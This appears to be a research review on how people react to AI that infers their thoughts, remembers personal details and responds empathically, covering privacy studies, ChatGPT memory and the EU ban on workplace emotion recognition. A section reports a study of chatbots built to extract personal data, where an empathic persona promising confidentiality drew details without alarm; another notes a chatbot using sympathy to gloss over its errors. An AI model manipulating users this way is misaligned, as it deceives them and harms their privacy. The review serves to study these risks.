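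The 2024 experiments give some support to the idea that familiarity helps. Having a mind of its own added less to a robot's eeriness among people interested in technology, and more among people with negative attitudes to robots. Grundke and colleagues had predicted the smaller effect partly because using a technology lets people gather information and weigh their concerns.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for machines that detect thoughts, because those robots had thoughts of their own and did not detect anyone else's. An interest in technology is also different from daily use, and people who enjoy technology may have found robots less eerie to begin with. In the 2022 experiments, the difference between the two detectors did not depend on participants' age, so there is no sign that younger people, who may have more experience with new technology, were less troubled by thought detection.

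Studies of chatbots suggest that people often welcome inferences about what they mean. Chatbot users in Suh and colleagues' study valued understanding above other aspects of empathy, and people trusted the Gemini chatbot more when it showed more understanding. Neither result covers eeriness, and in both cases the chatbot was helping with something the user had brought up. This is good evidence that people like a chatbot to understand their requests, but not that daily users would accept an AI that detects what they have chosen not to say.

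A better test would compare daily users of language models with people who rarely use them, and follow some new users for several months. Participants could rate an assistant that infers an intention from their request, one that infers it from their eye movements, and one that infers something unrelated to the task. If experience reduced unease only about the first assistant, people would have got used to help with their requests but not to mind reading in general. People's reactions to what an AI infers from their own chats are closer to this test than their ratings of Ellix are, but they involve privacy as well as eeriness.

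### Does an eerie machine lose people's trust?

Eeriness may affect whether people trust a machine. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Of the 41 that tested for a connection, 31 found one. Seventeen reported a direct effect on trust or something related to it, such as willingness to follow advice, and 24 reported an effect that was indirect or depended on circumstances. Ten of these studies reported both. The remaining ten of the 41 found no connection.

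In one of the strongest studies, by Mathur and Reichling (2016), people looked at pictures of robot faces and decided how much of a virtual $100 to entrust to each robot. They entrusted less to robots whose faces fell in the uncanny valley. In a study of 505 people by Jung and colleagues (2021), an almost human robot lost less trust as a tutor than as a hotel receptionist. In Kim's study of 119 people, however, highly realistic avatars seemed more uncanny than cartoonish ones but no less trustworthy.

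These findings may not apply to AI that infers thoughts and intentions, because the review covers discomfort with machines that look or sound almost human. Only two studies used chatbots, and in 42 studies participants saw pictures, videos or similar material instead of interacting with the machine. Alipour and colleagues also relied on each study's own interpretation when they counted the effects. No study measured trust through people's behaviour during a real interaction.

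One study in the review comes a little closer to the unease of having one's thoughts read, because it used something personal. In 2021, Weisman and Peña showed participants a talking AI avatar with their own face. The avatar did not directly reduce trust, but it made people uneasy, and this unease was linked to lower trust in messages written by AI. An AI that repeats a user's unspoken thoughts might have a similar effect, although guessing someone's thoughts is quite a different intrusion from copying their face.

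A machine that infers people's thoughts could also raise one kind of trust while lowering another. The review describes a common definition that divides trust into belief in someone's ability, good intentions and integrity. A correct guess about what a user is thinking is evidence of the machine's ability but not of its intentions, and it may make those intentions seem more important. People could therefore trust such a machine to be right and still not want it near them, a difference that a single question about trust would miss.

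Usefulness may outweigh some of the unease. In other experiments in the dissertation, Grundke had 104 people work with the robot NAO and 589 work with a simulated AI. Participants felt that a machine threatened their status when it did job-related tasks better than they did. Yet those who felt more threatened were, if anything, more willing to interact with it, and the best predictor of willingness was how useful the machine seemed. These machines did not read thoughts, but the result suggests that people who find a machine eerie may still be willing to use it. Ellix's thought detection had no stated benefit for the user, so participants had nothing to weigh against their unease.

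## When does an AI's inference about a user feel like an invasion of privacy?

An inference feels most invasive when it oversteps a boundary and the user did not know the system could make it. In the most direct study so far, regular ChatGPT users looked at conclusions that software had drawn from their own chats. They were mostly comfortable and often curious, but most found at least one conclusion that bothered them. They were much more comfortable with the chatbot's company using an inference than with advertisers or other apps using it. Employers and schools are a harder case because they have power over the people they assess, and the European Union has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

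### What a request for sick leave gives away

Monteiro and colleagues explain the difference between memory and inference with a user called Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write a sick leave request to her manager. If the system stores that she asked for sick leave, that is a memory, because Alice said so. A model could also draw on general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their bosses to infer roughly what position she holds, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health.

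In a more detailed version of the example, the user mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can hand over some client work that night. The software takes the recurring fever as a sign of a possible ongoing health problem. It also concludes from her offer to work, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure while ill. That conclusion could be false even if the software recorded her words accurately, because she might just as well enjoy her job or want to clear her desk.

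### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in 2004 as a way to judge whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms for sharing it, such as consent or confidentiality.

The table applies the theory to Alice's email. She is the person the information is about in every row.

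| Sender and recipient | Information | Terms | Does it fit the norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to her manager | She is ill and will be away | The manager can arrange cover | Yes |
| Alice to the chatbot | The same, plus the fever | The chatbot writes the email | Yes, for someone who chose to use it |
| The model to the chatbot's stored profile | A possible ongoing illness | Alice has agreed to none | Only if Alice would expect it |
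| The chatbot's owner to an advertiser | A possible ongoing illness | The advertiser can sell her something | Probably not |
| The chatbot's owner to her manager | She feels under pressure | The manager can assess her | No |

Inferences don't fit the theory well because nobody sends them in the ordinary sense. Alice could decide whether to mention her fever, but she had no chance to set terms for a conclusion she didn't know the model would draw. The conclusion that she feels under pressure is also information about her manager, who may never have used the chatbot.

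### Showing people 215 inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues' software, the Reflective Layer, analysed up to 100 recent conversations from each of the 18 participants' exported ChatGPT histories, using up to four of the user's messages per conversation. A small language model first extracted facts that the user had stated, then a stronger one (GPT-5.1) drew inferences from combinations of them. From an average of 208 messages per person, the software produced 554 facts and 411 inferences, about two inferences per message.

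The software also scored each inference for sensitivity, using questions adapted from contextual integrity. The questions covered the type of information, the social setting, whether the user would expect the inference, and the harm it could do if others learned of it.

After browsing the inferences about them, participants rated 12. They chose one that stood out in each of six categories: identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software then added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One participant had only 11, so the total is 215. This selection made the rated inferences more striking and more sensitive than most, so people may be more comfortable with the average inference than the results suggest.

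Even so, average comfort was 4.0 out of five. After the session, participants' ratings of their feelings averaged 4.3 for "interested" but about 1.7 for "upset" and "afraid". One compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns in their life. But 14 of the 18 gave at least one inference a comfort rating of 1 or 2. For one woman, an inference about how she had persevered through caregiving and a demanding course brought back painful memories and made her realise how much she had told OpenAI.

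### Why surprise matters

Participants rated how far each inference violated their personal boundaries (intrusiveness) and how unexpected it was (surprise).

| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but unsurprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Low on both | 82 | 4.82 |

The link between intrusiveness and comfort is not very informative, because people who feel that an inference violates their boundaries are unlikely to call it comfortable. The more interesting finding is that surprise predicted lower comfort even after the researchers accounted for intrusiveness. Intrusive inferences scored 1.43 points lower on comfort when they were also surprising, but that comparison includes only 12 intrusive inferences that people had expected.

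Fifteen of the 18 participants questioned how the system could have known something. One reacted to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated with "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected her earlier conversations to lead to that suggestion, though she didn't say it was wrong or regret what she had written. Her reaction resembles the unease people reported about a thought-detecting robot, although the system based its conclusion on her own words.

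The surprise also suggests that people often miss the privacy risk until someone shows it to them. Monteiro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Synthia Wang and others in which people struggled to predict what a model could infer from a text and to rewrite the text to prevent those inferences. Advising people to be careful about what they share helps little if they can't tell which details are revealing.

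### Wrong about the user, or right but unwelcome

Discomfort arose mainly when an inference misrepresented the participant or didn't match the use they expected the system to make of their words.

Participants found 22 of the 215 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, someone had pasted in the advertisement for a job they were applying for, and the software treated a detail in it as a fact about the applicant. In another, it inferred a lasting habit from a single request. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable. They concerned emotional subjects, unpublished research and, in one case, legal records related to gender identity.

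By a rough calculation from the published figures, participants were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inferences they judged wrong, but only 9% of those they judged right. Better accuracy would therefore remove much of the discomfort. It would not help the person with the legal records, who wanted the system not to mention something true.

Participants also saw little use in the system having 23 of the 166 accurate inferences. Twelve of the 18 people objected that an inference came from outside their main use of ChatGPT. For example, one used it for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Nine could not see why the system needed a piece of information it had inferred.

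Many of these objections depend on why the user typed the words. One participant brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the software inferred that they were interested in acting. Text from another person who shared the account caused similar mistakes. Participants did not regard asking for help with a task as permission for the software to build a lasting description of them.

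### OpenAI, advertisers and other apps

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference.

| Who would use the inference, and for what | All inferences | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve future conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant advertisements | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Third-party tools, to personalise actions for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

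Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns averaged 3.56 for the platform. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with OpenAI and were getting something in return, which wasn't true of advertisers. Some also feared that companies would exploit weaknesses such as a health problem. Participants were more willing to let the platform use an inference when they thought it useful for the system to know, but usefulness didn't affect their comfort with advertisers.

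The low score for third-party tools is harder to interpret because about half of the participants found the idea too abstract to distinguish from advertising. They gave both uses the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences. People's willingness to let an AI act on an inference is also separate from their willingness to let it draw one.

The questions tied each recipient to one purpose, so the study can't show whether people distrust advertisers or dislike advertising. They also didn't cover an AI company choosing advertisements for its users, though Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has introduced advertisements that draw on what people discuss with ChatGPT. A user who is happy for the company to improve its answers may be much less happy for it to choose advertisements for them.

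The study had only 18 participants, all living in the US, and 15 of them used a language model every day. Each had to have used ChatGPT at least 20 times in six months, which ruled out anyone who avoids it for fear of what it might learn. Their comfort with OpenAI is unsurprising, since they had already trusted it with their chats. The gap between their comfort with the platform and with advertisers is better evidence, because the same people rated the same inferences for both.

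### What ChatGPT remembers

Memory is easier to study than inference because users can export what ChatGPT has saved. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 regular users, most of them in the US and Europe. For 4% of the memories, the user had just asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked, although the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and may have missed less direct ones.

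About half of the memories (52%) contained psychological information, such as what a user wanted, believed or felt. One example in the paper is a user's fear of failure over career decisions. Most memories (84%) came directly from what the user had said, so they were not inferences as Monteiro and colleagues use the term. Still, a person who mentions a fear once may be surprised that it was stored permanently.

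In February 2024, OpenAI said that it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details such as health unless users asked it to, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). Dash and colleagues nevertheless found health information in ChatGPT's memories for 35% of participants. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the memories, and its labels matched those of human annotators only about 74% of the time.

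An AI's memory of what a user has shared can be valuable. Axios describes a woman who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. Based on laboratory results she had uploaded earlier, it suggested one that a nurse had left out, and the nurse agreed. She probably welcomed this because ChatGPT used her health information to give health advice.

### Reactions when a chatbot recalls the past

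People tend to react worse to a list of everything a chatbot has stored than to a chatbot that recalls something relevant. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They considered its memory more detailed and less forgetful than a person's, but also helpful for building a relationship.

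Reactions were milder in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), where 14 of 20 participants looked through the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. They generally found the memories accurate, although some were out of date or came from one-off conversations. They worried less about mistakes than about whether ChatGPT should have kept the information at all. Some said they might share less in future, while others did not object as long as the memories improved the answers.

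A much larger experiment found little sign of unease. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third received neither. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but neither personalised version seemed significantly creepier or less appropriate than the third, and neither led to significantly more regret about sharing information. According to one caption in the paper, memory made the chatbot less creepy, but that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.15).

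On the first day, users of the two personalised versions were less inclined to follow the advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know the user too soon may feel presumptuous. However, the version with memory had nothing to remember that day, and the researchers acknowledge that its different instructions may explain the result.

Contextual integrity helps explain why this memory caused so little trouble. The chatbot recalled a conversation about relationships during another one the next day, and the information stayed with the same recipient. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' participants were confronted with details from many separate occasions.

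The questionnaire is harder for the theory to explain. Researchers presented it to participants as an eligibility check, then used the answers to personalise advice. This change of purpose should have bothered people, but there was no significant sign that it did. Volunteers may expect researchers to use whatever answers they give, and these participants could skip any question. People might be bothered if a bank did the same.

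How a chatbot uses a memory also affects how people feel about it. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of companion chatbots distinguished between acting on a memory and announcing it. For example, a companion could suggest a quiet evening after a user's hard week, or it could say, "I remember that you had a hard week." They also wanted memories to suit the moment. One user wanted the companion to ask before using some memories, while another cared more about being able to mark them as wrong or outdated.

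People can react differently to a chatbot that remembers what they told it. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), some participants felt closer to a chatbot that continued from their previous conversation, but others were uneasy that it had kept their answers, especially those about emotional subjects.

### What people hide, delete and check

Users take precautions, but often misunderstand how a chatbot's memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users. Some believed that a chatbot remembered things only within one conversation, which would give them no reason to delete anything afterwards. Others thought that their chats became part of the model's training, and several said they didn't know. To protect themselves, participants withheld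 details, disguised them or avoided the memory feature.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 US users who had wanted an AI to forget something. The study recruited only people who had wanted this, so it does not show how common the wish is. The incidents fell into 15 categories. Some were familiar, such as health, money and sex, but others, such as loneliness, low self-esteem and quarrels with acquaintances, rarely appear on legal lists of sensitive data. Users could also accept an AI remembering one fact about a subject but not another. For example, a user might be content for an AI to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

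Many of these people could not practically have withheld the details, because the AI needed that information to help them. Others had written more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. Afterwards, some deleted the information repeatedly without feeling sure it was gone.

Xu and colleagues watched 15 people try to manage a chatbot's memory, and only three found the usual controls without help. One participant asked the chatbot to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The participant said "I don't believe it" when the chatbot claimed not to remember the number, which was still visible higher up in the chat.

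The researchers also tested their own system, which lets users choose in advance which of the 15 categories to keep out of memory. Twelve of the 15 participants found its behaviour easier to understand than that of the ordinary controls. Four protected every category, while others made exceptions. One, for example, wanted the AI to remember their professional background. The system sometimes protected too much. One participant pointed out that it would treat a fictional character's traumatic past as sensitive, although a novelist would want the AI to remember it. Participants were reacting to a single session, so the results do not show whether people would keep their choices up to date.

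Companion chatbot users interviewed in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) sometimes deleted conversations to shape what the companion "knew" about them. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants felt better protected by an option to delete than by a switch to turn memory on or off, and some described deleting a chat as a way to move on from a bad period.

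Companies differ on whether an AI's memory should include sensitive information by default. According to Xu and colleagues, Anthropic introduced a setting in August 2026 that keeps subjects such as health, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory by default. OpenAI states that sensitive information may appear in ChatGPT's memory and recommends temporary chats for users who want to prevent this. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that a newer version of this memory, called Dreaming, continually combines and updates information from a user's chats, and that users can't see all of the result. If so, users could not check everything ChatGPT has concluded about them.

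### When the recipient is an employer or a school

Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study trusted the platform largely because they had chosen it. Employees rarely choose the software that monitors them, and their employer can use inferences about their mood to decide their pay or promotion.

Companies already sell software that they claim measures workers' stress, alertness and attention, as *My Boss the Computer* (2021) describes. Employers can present it as support, but *A Survey of Passive Sensing for Workplace Wellbeing and Productivity* (2022) warns that small differences can determine whether people regard the same technology as supportive or as surveillance.

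Two US studies published in 2023 suggest that many workers would see emotion recognition by employers as surveillance. For one of them, *Emotion AI at Work*, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 workers, who considered it a deep violation of privacy. The study also found that workers may control the feelings they display to keep their real ones private. A system meant to detect stress could therefore add to it, and would measure the feelings workers display instead of the ones they have.

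In *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Shanley Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 US adults. Respondents could imagine benefits, such as an employer noticing that staff need help, but the risks outweighed these benefits. They feared for their jobs and expected the technology to increase bias, and some thought they would hide their emotions or leave. Most had probably never worked under such a system, so their answers are better evidence of what people fear than of what happens.

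Asking workers for consent may not solve the problem, because they may worry about how refusing will look. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023) addresses this difficulty. Pupils are in a similar position, since the people who would receive reports on their boredom or anxiety also grade them.

This difference in power also limits what we can conclude from the 2023 survey of technology workers. Those who wanted an AI to perceive their emotions were thinking of assistants that would help them, so their answers do not show that they wanted their employer to know how they felt.

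### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. The main reasons given in the Act's preamble are that emotion recognition is unreliable, particularly across cultures and individuals, and that workers and students are in a weaker position than those who would use it on them.

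The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to systems that detect emotion from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. This follows the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces. On this reading, an employer may not use software to detect anger in an employee's voice or way of typing, but the ban does not cover software that detects it in the words of an email. The Act's preamble also says that tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion, so a system that warns drowsy drivers is allowed.

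Article 5(1)(f) leaves a large gap for chatbots because it doesn't cover emotions inferred from text alone. If an office assistant concludes from "I've been at this since six" that a user is fed up, the article would not stop it from telling the manager. Other laws might, including the EU's data protection rules. But the worker's objection would be much the same whether the assistant drew that conclusion from their voice or their text.

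The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. AKOS describes new prohibitions added to Article 5, and Agent Liability EU's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, written shortly before the amendments were adopted, states that the existing prohibitions are unchanged. The new ones cover apps that create fake nude images and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and they have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The ban on emotion recognition at work and school is therefore still in force in December 2026.

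The Act classes emotion recognition elsewhere, such as in shops or call centres that analyse customers, as high-risk, so the makers and users of these systems will have to meet extra requirements. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights organisation EDRi complains that lawmakers also failed to deal with emotion recognition used on migrants, who may find it even harder than employees to refuse.

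## Does empathic behaviour lead users to disclose more than they intended?

Users say they tell a chatbot more when it seems to understand them, even if they are sure it feels nothing. Experiments partly support this. People give slightly more personal replies to a partner who talks about feelings, and an empathic manner makes them less wary of personal questions. But most of the experiments don't measure whether people revealed more than they intended, so the evidence on that comes mainly from interviews.

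### Five parts of empathy, three of them found in AI

The most direct evidence comes from 21 interviews that Cao and colleagues held between June and August 2025 and published in October 2026. All the participants used ChatGPT and had turned to a chatbot for therapy or companionship, and about half used one every day. The interviewers asked them what empathy meant to them, first in general and then in an AI, before bringing up privacy. The researchers sorted the answers into five components.

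| Component | What participants meant by it | Did they see it in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions accurately and in depth | Yes |
| Resonating | Feeling emotions that match the other person's | No |
| Caring | Feeling genuine concern for the other person | No |
| Expressing | Showing empathy through encouragement, validation or a non-judgmental tone | Yes |
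| Helping | Giving practical advice, or disagreeing when that is useful | Yes |

Almost all participants (16 to 20 of 21) considered AI empathy a simulation, and most (12 to 15) said that resonating and caring were missing. Neither understanding nor caring can be observed directly, but participants felt they had evidence of understanding when a chatbot remembered details, asked perceptive follow-up questions or did more than repeat their words.

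Almost all of them nevertheless said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and some had told it about grief or trauma. They linked this to its understanding and supportive expressions. One participant said a chatbot had inferred reasons for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned, which made them feel less alone and more willing to describe what had happened. Surprising inferences often bothered the people in Monteiro and colleagues' study, but this participant had raised the subject and wanted the insight.

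Some recent laws require AI companions to tell users, at the start of a conversation and periodically afterwards, that they are not talking to a human. Cao and colleagues doubt that such reminders are enough, because their participants already knew they were talking to an AI and confided in it anyway.

Not every interview supports that argument. One participant thought people let their guard down with an empathic chatbot because it "seems more human and less robotic". Another said they would be less open about trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake. A reminder might make these two more careful. Others saw the lack of real empathy as an advantage because they felt less embarrassed in front of a computer program than in front of a person.

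A few participants also assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their data better. One expected better protection from Flourish, the wellness app, but suspected that people might read ChatGPT conversations or use them for training. Users can't tell from a chatbot's tone how its owner stores data, so this assumption could lead them to confide in a product that protects their data poorly.

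Some participants brought up oversharing before the interviewers asked about privacy. Yet most did nothing to protect themselves during empathic conversations. A few typed instead of speaking, because they found it easier to get carried away in a voice conversation and reveal something like their medical history.

### When sympathy made people say less

Empathy could also discourage disclosure. A few participants became suspicious when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One complained that the chatbot "glosses over errors or a refusal to respond" and reacts only to the user's irritation. Another felt slightly manipulated and less inclined to open up.

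This fits the customer service experiments by Han, Yin and Zhang, in which people rated a chatbot lower when it expressed empathy about its own failure. The interviews suggest a further drawback, because a user who feels managed may stop giving details the chatbot needs to fix the problem. They also suggest that sympathetic wording doesn't increase disclosure by itself. It worked for these users when they also got help, or when they had only wanted someone to listen.

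### Which came first, the empathy or the disclosure?

Interviews can't establish that empathy caused people to share more, because a chatbot usually expresses sympathy in response to something painful the user has just revealed. One participant, for example, described telling ChatGPT about a hard day and a difficult client and then receiving encouragement. The interviewers also asked directly about sharing during empathic exchanges, which may have encouraged participants to connect the two.

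Disclosing more can also make a chatbot seem more responsive. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, researchers programmed a chatbot to ask either small-talk questions or deep, personal ones. People opened up when it asked the deeper questions, and having opened up, they found it more responsive to their needs. Users could therefore feel understood partly because they had already disclosed so much.

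To separate cause from effect, researchers have to decide how a chatbot will behave before the user says anything. Most experiments that do this vary whether the chatbot talks about itself, not how much understanding it shows, which is the component that Cao and colleagues' participants emphasised.

### Chatbots that confide first

When one person reveals something private, the other often feels some pressure to do the same. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) tested whether this also happens with a chatbot. For three weeks, 47 students in Japan chatted with a mostly scripted chatbot for about seven to ten minutes a day. All of them answered questions about their mood and their day and, every other day, sensitive questions such as whether they had ever experienced abuse.

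The chatbot also made small talk with two of the three groups. It gave one group fairly general answers about itself and described deeper thoughts and feelings to the other. The control group had no small talk. The chatbot said nothing about itself to any group during the daily journal and the sensitive questions.

Students whose chatbot shared the most about itself disclosed more deeply throughout the three weeks. They also felt closer to it and enjoyed the conversations more. But the chatbot's disclosures made almost no difference to how much information students revealed in their daily journal entries, which raters scored at 2.00 on average when the chatbot disclosed nothing, 2.04 when it disclosed a little and 2.10 when it disclosed a lot. Such disclosures may matter more when users have something they want to keep private.

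The extra small talk could explain some of the difference from the control group, but not the difference between the two groups that had it. The chatbot also told students that its stories came from a human counsellor's background, so the students may have been responding partly to a real person's experiences. Since students could skip any question without penalty, the results don't show that they revealed things against their will.

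*Dialoging Resonance (2021)* reports a similar effect, in which people matched a chatbot's level of disclosure more closely when discussing COVID-19 than when discussing films.

More recent experiments are less consistent. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students in Germany exchanged written answers to questions such as what they valued most in a friendship. Their partner's answers came from either real students or PaLM 2, a very old Google model. In the first of two experiments, every participant believed their partner was human.

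The researchers measured self-disclosure as the proportion of words about oneself, emotions and social life. PaLM 2's answers scored higher than the human ones (38.0 against 32.3), and the students who read them also disclosed slightly more (34.8 against 33.3). The effect on the students was about d = 0.3 and only just significant (p = 0.049). The partner's answers were written in advance, so they could not respond to what the student said. The result is therefore evidence that people disclose more when their partner does, but not that empathy makes them disclose more. Counting words is also a crude measure, since "I love my friends" scores highly but reveals little.

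*Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (Shan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis with 94 participants, found the opposite. People's stated willingness to share fell more with a chatbot that claimed it had also felt overwhelmed by exams than with one that offered facts or one that disclosed nothing. This result deserves little weight because participants played a stressed student and revealed nothing about themselves, but it fits Seitz's finding that expressed feelings make a health chatbot seem less authentic.

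### Chatbots built to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone uses empathy to gather data. They randomly assigned 502 adults to chatbots running on open models from several years ago. Participants chatted about whatever they liked and learned the study's real purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

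The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect personal details. A direct one openly asked for them, and a third gave a useful answer before asking. The empathic chatbot did the same as the third, and also validated people's feelings, told short stories about others in similar situations and promised confidentiality.

| Chatbot | Personal details collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
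|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Close to none | Low | 3 |
| Empathic | More than the ordinary one | Lower than for the other two that asked | 4 |
| Useful answer, then a question | More than the empathic one | High | 17 |
| Direct | More than the empathic one | High | 16 |

The false details come from a sample of 70 people who admitted giving some. The researchers could check 41 of them against recruitment records or obvious signs in the chat, and confirmed 40.

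The ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal details, so it is a poor comparison for judging the effect of empathy. The chatbot that answered and then asked is a better comparison. It asked about as often as the empathic chatbot but collected more details. Some of that difference may consist of invented details, which the count included. A hobby and a health condition also counted as one detail each, so the count can't show which chatbot's users revealed more sensitive information.

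People's wariness clearly differed between the chatbots. Participants showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the one that answered first. Nobody reported discomfort with the empathic chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. One participant said its manner "made me feel comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

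Zhan and colleagues call this strategy the most effective because it obtained mostly truthful information without raising alarm. That is a fair description of the risk, but empathy may not explain all of the effect. The promise of confidentiality could have reassured people by itself, and the empathic chatbot's questions also stayed closer to what people wanted to discuss. Conversation of any kind also drew out more than a form did. Only 24% of people gave any personal data on a form before chatting, compared with over 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that asked for it.

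### Would a reminder help?

Kleinert and colleagues' second experiment tests Cao and colleagues' doubts about reminders. Of its 334 students, some believed they were exchanging answers with a human and others with an AI. The two groups had almost identical self-disclosure scores (34.1 in both, p = 0.82). Those who believed their partner was an AI wrote about 8% less, an average of 182 words against 198, and felt less close to their partner.

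Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* describes an older experiment with a similar result, in which people disclosed just as much to a partner they thought was a chatbot. In contrast, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults wrote more to a chatbot introduced as "Sam", a human research assistant, than to the same chatbot introduced as "Chatbot D12", although most of them suspected that both were chatbots. This suggests that a human name and introduction can increase disclosure even among people who don't believe them, so removing such cues might limit disclosure more than adding a reminder that the partner is a chatbot. However, participants used more emotional language with D12, and the sample was tiny.

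A reminder that an AI isn't human could even encourage disclosure among people who confide in it for that reason. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,400 people in Japan. Respondents could say they used AI because they needn't worry what a non-human partner thinks of them. Of those who chose this reason and felt that the AI reasoned as they did, 52.5% had consulted it about something they couldn't tell others. The figure was 40.7% for those who only chose the reason, 16.8% for those who only felt that the AI reasoned as they did, and 8.9% for those who did neither.

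These are correlations, and people who use AI to avoid being judged probably already have something to confide. The survey's measures are also rough, and the two groups who gave this reason had only 152 people between them. Most of the people who had confided in an AI (176 of 289) neither gave the reason nor saw the similarity, so Shibuya's explanation covers only a minority of them.

Participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns (2025)* described their mental health conversations with chatbots as "nonjudgmental", which the researchers connect with the chatbots' human-like qualities. But users might equally call a chatbot nonjudgmental because it is a machine. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, Cox (2025) suggests that showing a chatbot's reasoning could encourage disclosure, because people often hold back when they don't know how a listener will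 react.

### Regret, harm and benefit

These experiments show what people reveal during a study, but provide little evidence about whether they later regret it or are harmed by it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization (2026)*, which examines health information in ChatGPT's logs and memory, similarly criticises earlier disclosure research for focusing on the conversation and neglecting what happens afterwards.

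Other chatbot studies offer some evidence about regret over disclosure, but not about whether empathy causes it. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study had told an AI things they later wanted it to forget. In Google DeepMind's experiment, personalisation did not significantly increase regret.

Disclosure can also do people good. In the experiment described by Public Health Post, participants felt better and more understood after talking about emotions than after talking about facts, whether they thought their partner was a human or a chatbot. Park, Park and Seo, in *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, report that students described the causes of their stress more concretely to a chatbot that shared its own worries first. Stress scores based on these conversations were more often within one point of a standard questionnaire's scores than those based on conversations with a chatbot that shared nothing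 (0.94 against 0.86).

Whether disclosure does harm depends largely on who receives the information, as contextual integrity would suggest. Later in Lee's research, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional and invited students to share their answers with them, and the students kept disclosing as deeply as before. Continued disclosure is useful if the new recipient is there to help, but it also suggests that trust in a chatbot can carry over to whoever is behind it.

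A user's own regret would not capture every harm, because people also disclose things about others. One participant in Zhan and colleagues' study gave a chatbot their siblings' names, addresses and occupations without the siblings having a say, and objected only when the chatbot suddenly asked for contact information.

### The controls users asked for

Cao and colleagues' participants wanted to keep the empathy but to control its timing, amount and kind. Most wanted it for personal matters but not when they needed facts or had work to finish. One participant wanted agreement when venting but a neutral view of a disagreement with her husband. Another worried that a chatbot would tell people who were trying to change that they were fine as they were.

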